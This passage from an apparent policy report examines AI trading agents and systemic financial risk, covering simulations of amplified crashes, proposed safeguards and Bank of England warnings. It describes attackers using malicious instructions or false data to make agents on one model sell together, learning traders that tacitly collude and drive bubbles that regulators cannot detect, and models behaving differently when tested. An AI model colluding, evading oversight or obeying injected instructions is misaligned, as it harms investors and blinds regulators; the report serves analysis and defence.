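Kohli compared these agents with older automated advisers that had identical views but reviewed each client only once every 21 trading days, on staggered dates. The AI agents caused falls about 1.5 to 1.9 times as large, but the margin of error is wide. With 5% of the market, the estimate was 1.82 plus or minus 0.79, so the true difference could be close to zero.

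The effects are larger when the model replays real crises. Kohli estimates that AI agents managing 10% of the market would have deepened the 2020 crash by 8.6 percentage points. In 2008 they would have made the final low slightly less severe, because they would have sold early and started buying again before the bottom.

#### How far the selling limits itself

Kohli's results give some support to the view that markets limit such failures. In a simplified version of the model, an initial fall is multiplied by 1 / (1 − k), where k is the further percentage fall that each 1% fall causes through the agents' selling. If k is 0.5, the fall doubles, and if k reaches 1, it never stops. In the full model with realistic settings, Kohli found no market share at which the fall never stopped.

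Selling stays contained in Kohli's model because the model assumes that a sale four times as large moves the price only twice as far, so each further round of selling does less damage for its size. Studies of ordinary large orders support this "square-root law". But prices can move much further when it fails, as in the sterling crash, which was about three times as large as the highest prediction based on normal trading. Kohli does let sales have more effect in volatile markets, and also tested a version with extra withdrawal of liquidity. However, the model caps the agents' daily trading and halts the whole market after a 7% fall, so some of the containment was built in.

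The model also leaves out traders who might buy from the agents at a profit, or sell ahead of them and make things worse. Its shortest step is a day, so it can't produce a crash that lasts 40 seconds.

A fall that builds up over days would give people much longer to respond than HanMag or even Knight had. They might still not act, because nothing would appear to be broken. Someone checking a single agent would find it doing what its designers intended, as with the sell program of 2010, and no single company would see all the selling. Kohli proposes that regulators add up the agents' trades across companies, using methods that keep individual clients' trades private. An index based on these totals explained 56% of the variation in later falls across simulated markets that Kohli had not used to fit it, while the concentration of providers explained essentially none.

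Kohli also tested ways to make the falls smaller. Spreading trades over five days reduced the falls by 24%, and giving agents different selling thresholds reduced them by 52%. Combining both measures with a cap on the agents' trading in stressed markets reduced the falls by 63%, with no measurable cost to clients. Dividing the clients equally among ten AI providers made almost no difference.

Having many providers helps if one of them fails. The market fell by 1.05% when Kohli fed false bad news to a provider serving 80% of the agents, but by only 0.19% when the provider was one of ten equal ones.

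*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) examines deliberate attacks of this kind. An attacker could use malicious instructions or false market data to make all the trading agents on one model sell or withdraw their offers at once. The study classes a large enough sale as catastrophic because it is irrevocable, and argues that adding more agents on the same model only makes the target more attractive. The argument about correction uses "catastrophic" in a different sense, since sales that cannot be undone might still cause nothing worse than a financial crisis. But such an attack would not require the agents to have goals of their own, because the attacker would supply one.

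### Speculators that plan

Unlike the software in the market cases, some AI traders work out their own strategies. The economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji have studied such traders in simulated markets. These programs learn by trial and error instead of following a strategy that a person gave them (Goldstein 2026, *AI Trading in Financial Markets*).

Their method, Q-learning, uses a table with an estimated payoff for every combination of market conditions and possible action. After each trade, the program adjusts the relevant estimate. In a simplified form, with w as the weight on new experience:

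new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × latest result

If the old estimate is $10, the latest result is $20 and w is 0.1, the new estimate is $11. The program mostly chooses the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another one, and it experiments less as it learns.

In the first set of experiments, several of these programs received information about an asset's value and chose how heavily to trade on it. If they all trade heavily, they compete away much of their profit. Over a wide range of conditions, they learned to hold back, as a cartel would, although they never communicated. When prices contained little random noise, they held back because they had learned that the others would retaliate against heavy trading. When noise was high, they stopped trading heavily after some bad results, which Goldstein calls "artificial stupidity". At moderate levels of noise, they did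 not collude.

The programs in the second set of experiments could also anticipate what would happen next and plan for it. When the asset's value rose, they bought together and pushed the price too high. Trend-following investors then bought too, and the programs sold to them at a profit. Goldstein's slides describe the result as a bubble followed by a "crash-like reversal".

The planning programs move prices in a way that looks a little like a flash crash, but they do so because it is profitable. By contrast, the owner of the program that sold 75,000 E-mini contracts in 2010 gained nothing from pushing down the price and would have preferred to sell at a higher one. The argument about systems without persistent goals therefore does not cover the planning programs, and the market cases provide little evidence about them. Even the simpler learning programs are a borderline case, because they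 change their behaviour in response to obstacles.

A trading program can plan to make money without resisting shutdown. It chooses between trades, and no trade would stop its owner from switching it off. But the owner would have difficulty knowing there was a reason to, because a firm whose program had learned to collude would see healthy profits and no errors. Regulators usually look for communication or intent to prove collusion, and they would find neither. Detection could take far longer than it did in any of the market cases, while other investors kept trading at slightly worse prices.

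Goldstein considers these experiments quite credible as a guide to real markets because an AI agent, unlike a person in a laboratory, does not know that it is in an experiment. That argument is reasonable for a program that consists of a table of payoffs, but less safe for more capable models, since Breeden noted evidence that some of them behave differently in tests. Simulated markets are also simpler than real ones, and the collusion in these experiments depended on how noisy prices were.

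Hall returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 in a speech that the Bank of England's *Speeches* page lists as "Principals and Agents". Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

Hall had proposed some safeguards two years earlier in the speech *Monsters in the deep?* (2024). According to Regulation Tomorrow (2024), they included extensive training, tests in simulated markets with many agents, and closely monitored risk and stop-loss limits. Tests with many agents are a good way to look for collusion, which would not appear if a firm tested its program alone. Loss limits would protect the firm that sets them, as they would have protected Knight. But if many firms' programs held similar positions and reached their limits together,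 closing those positions could cause the kind of fall the limits were meant to guard against.
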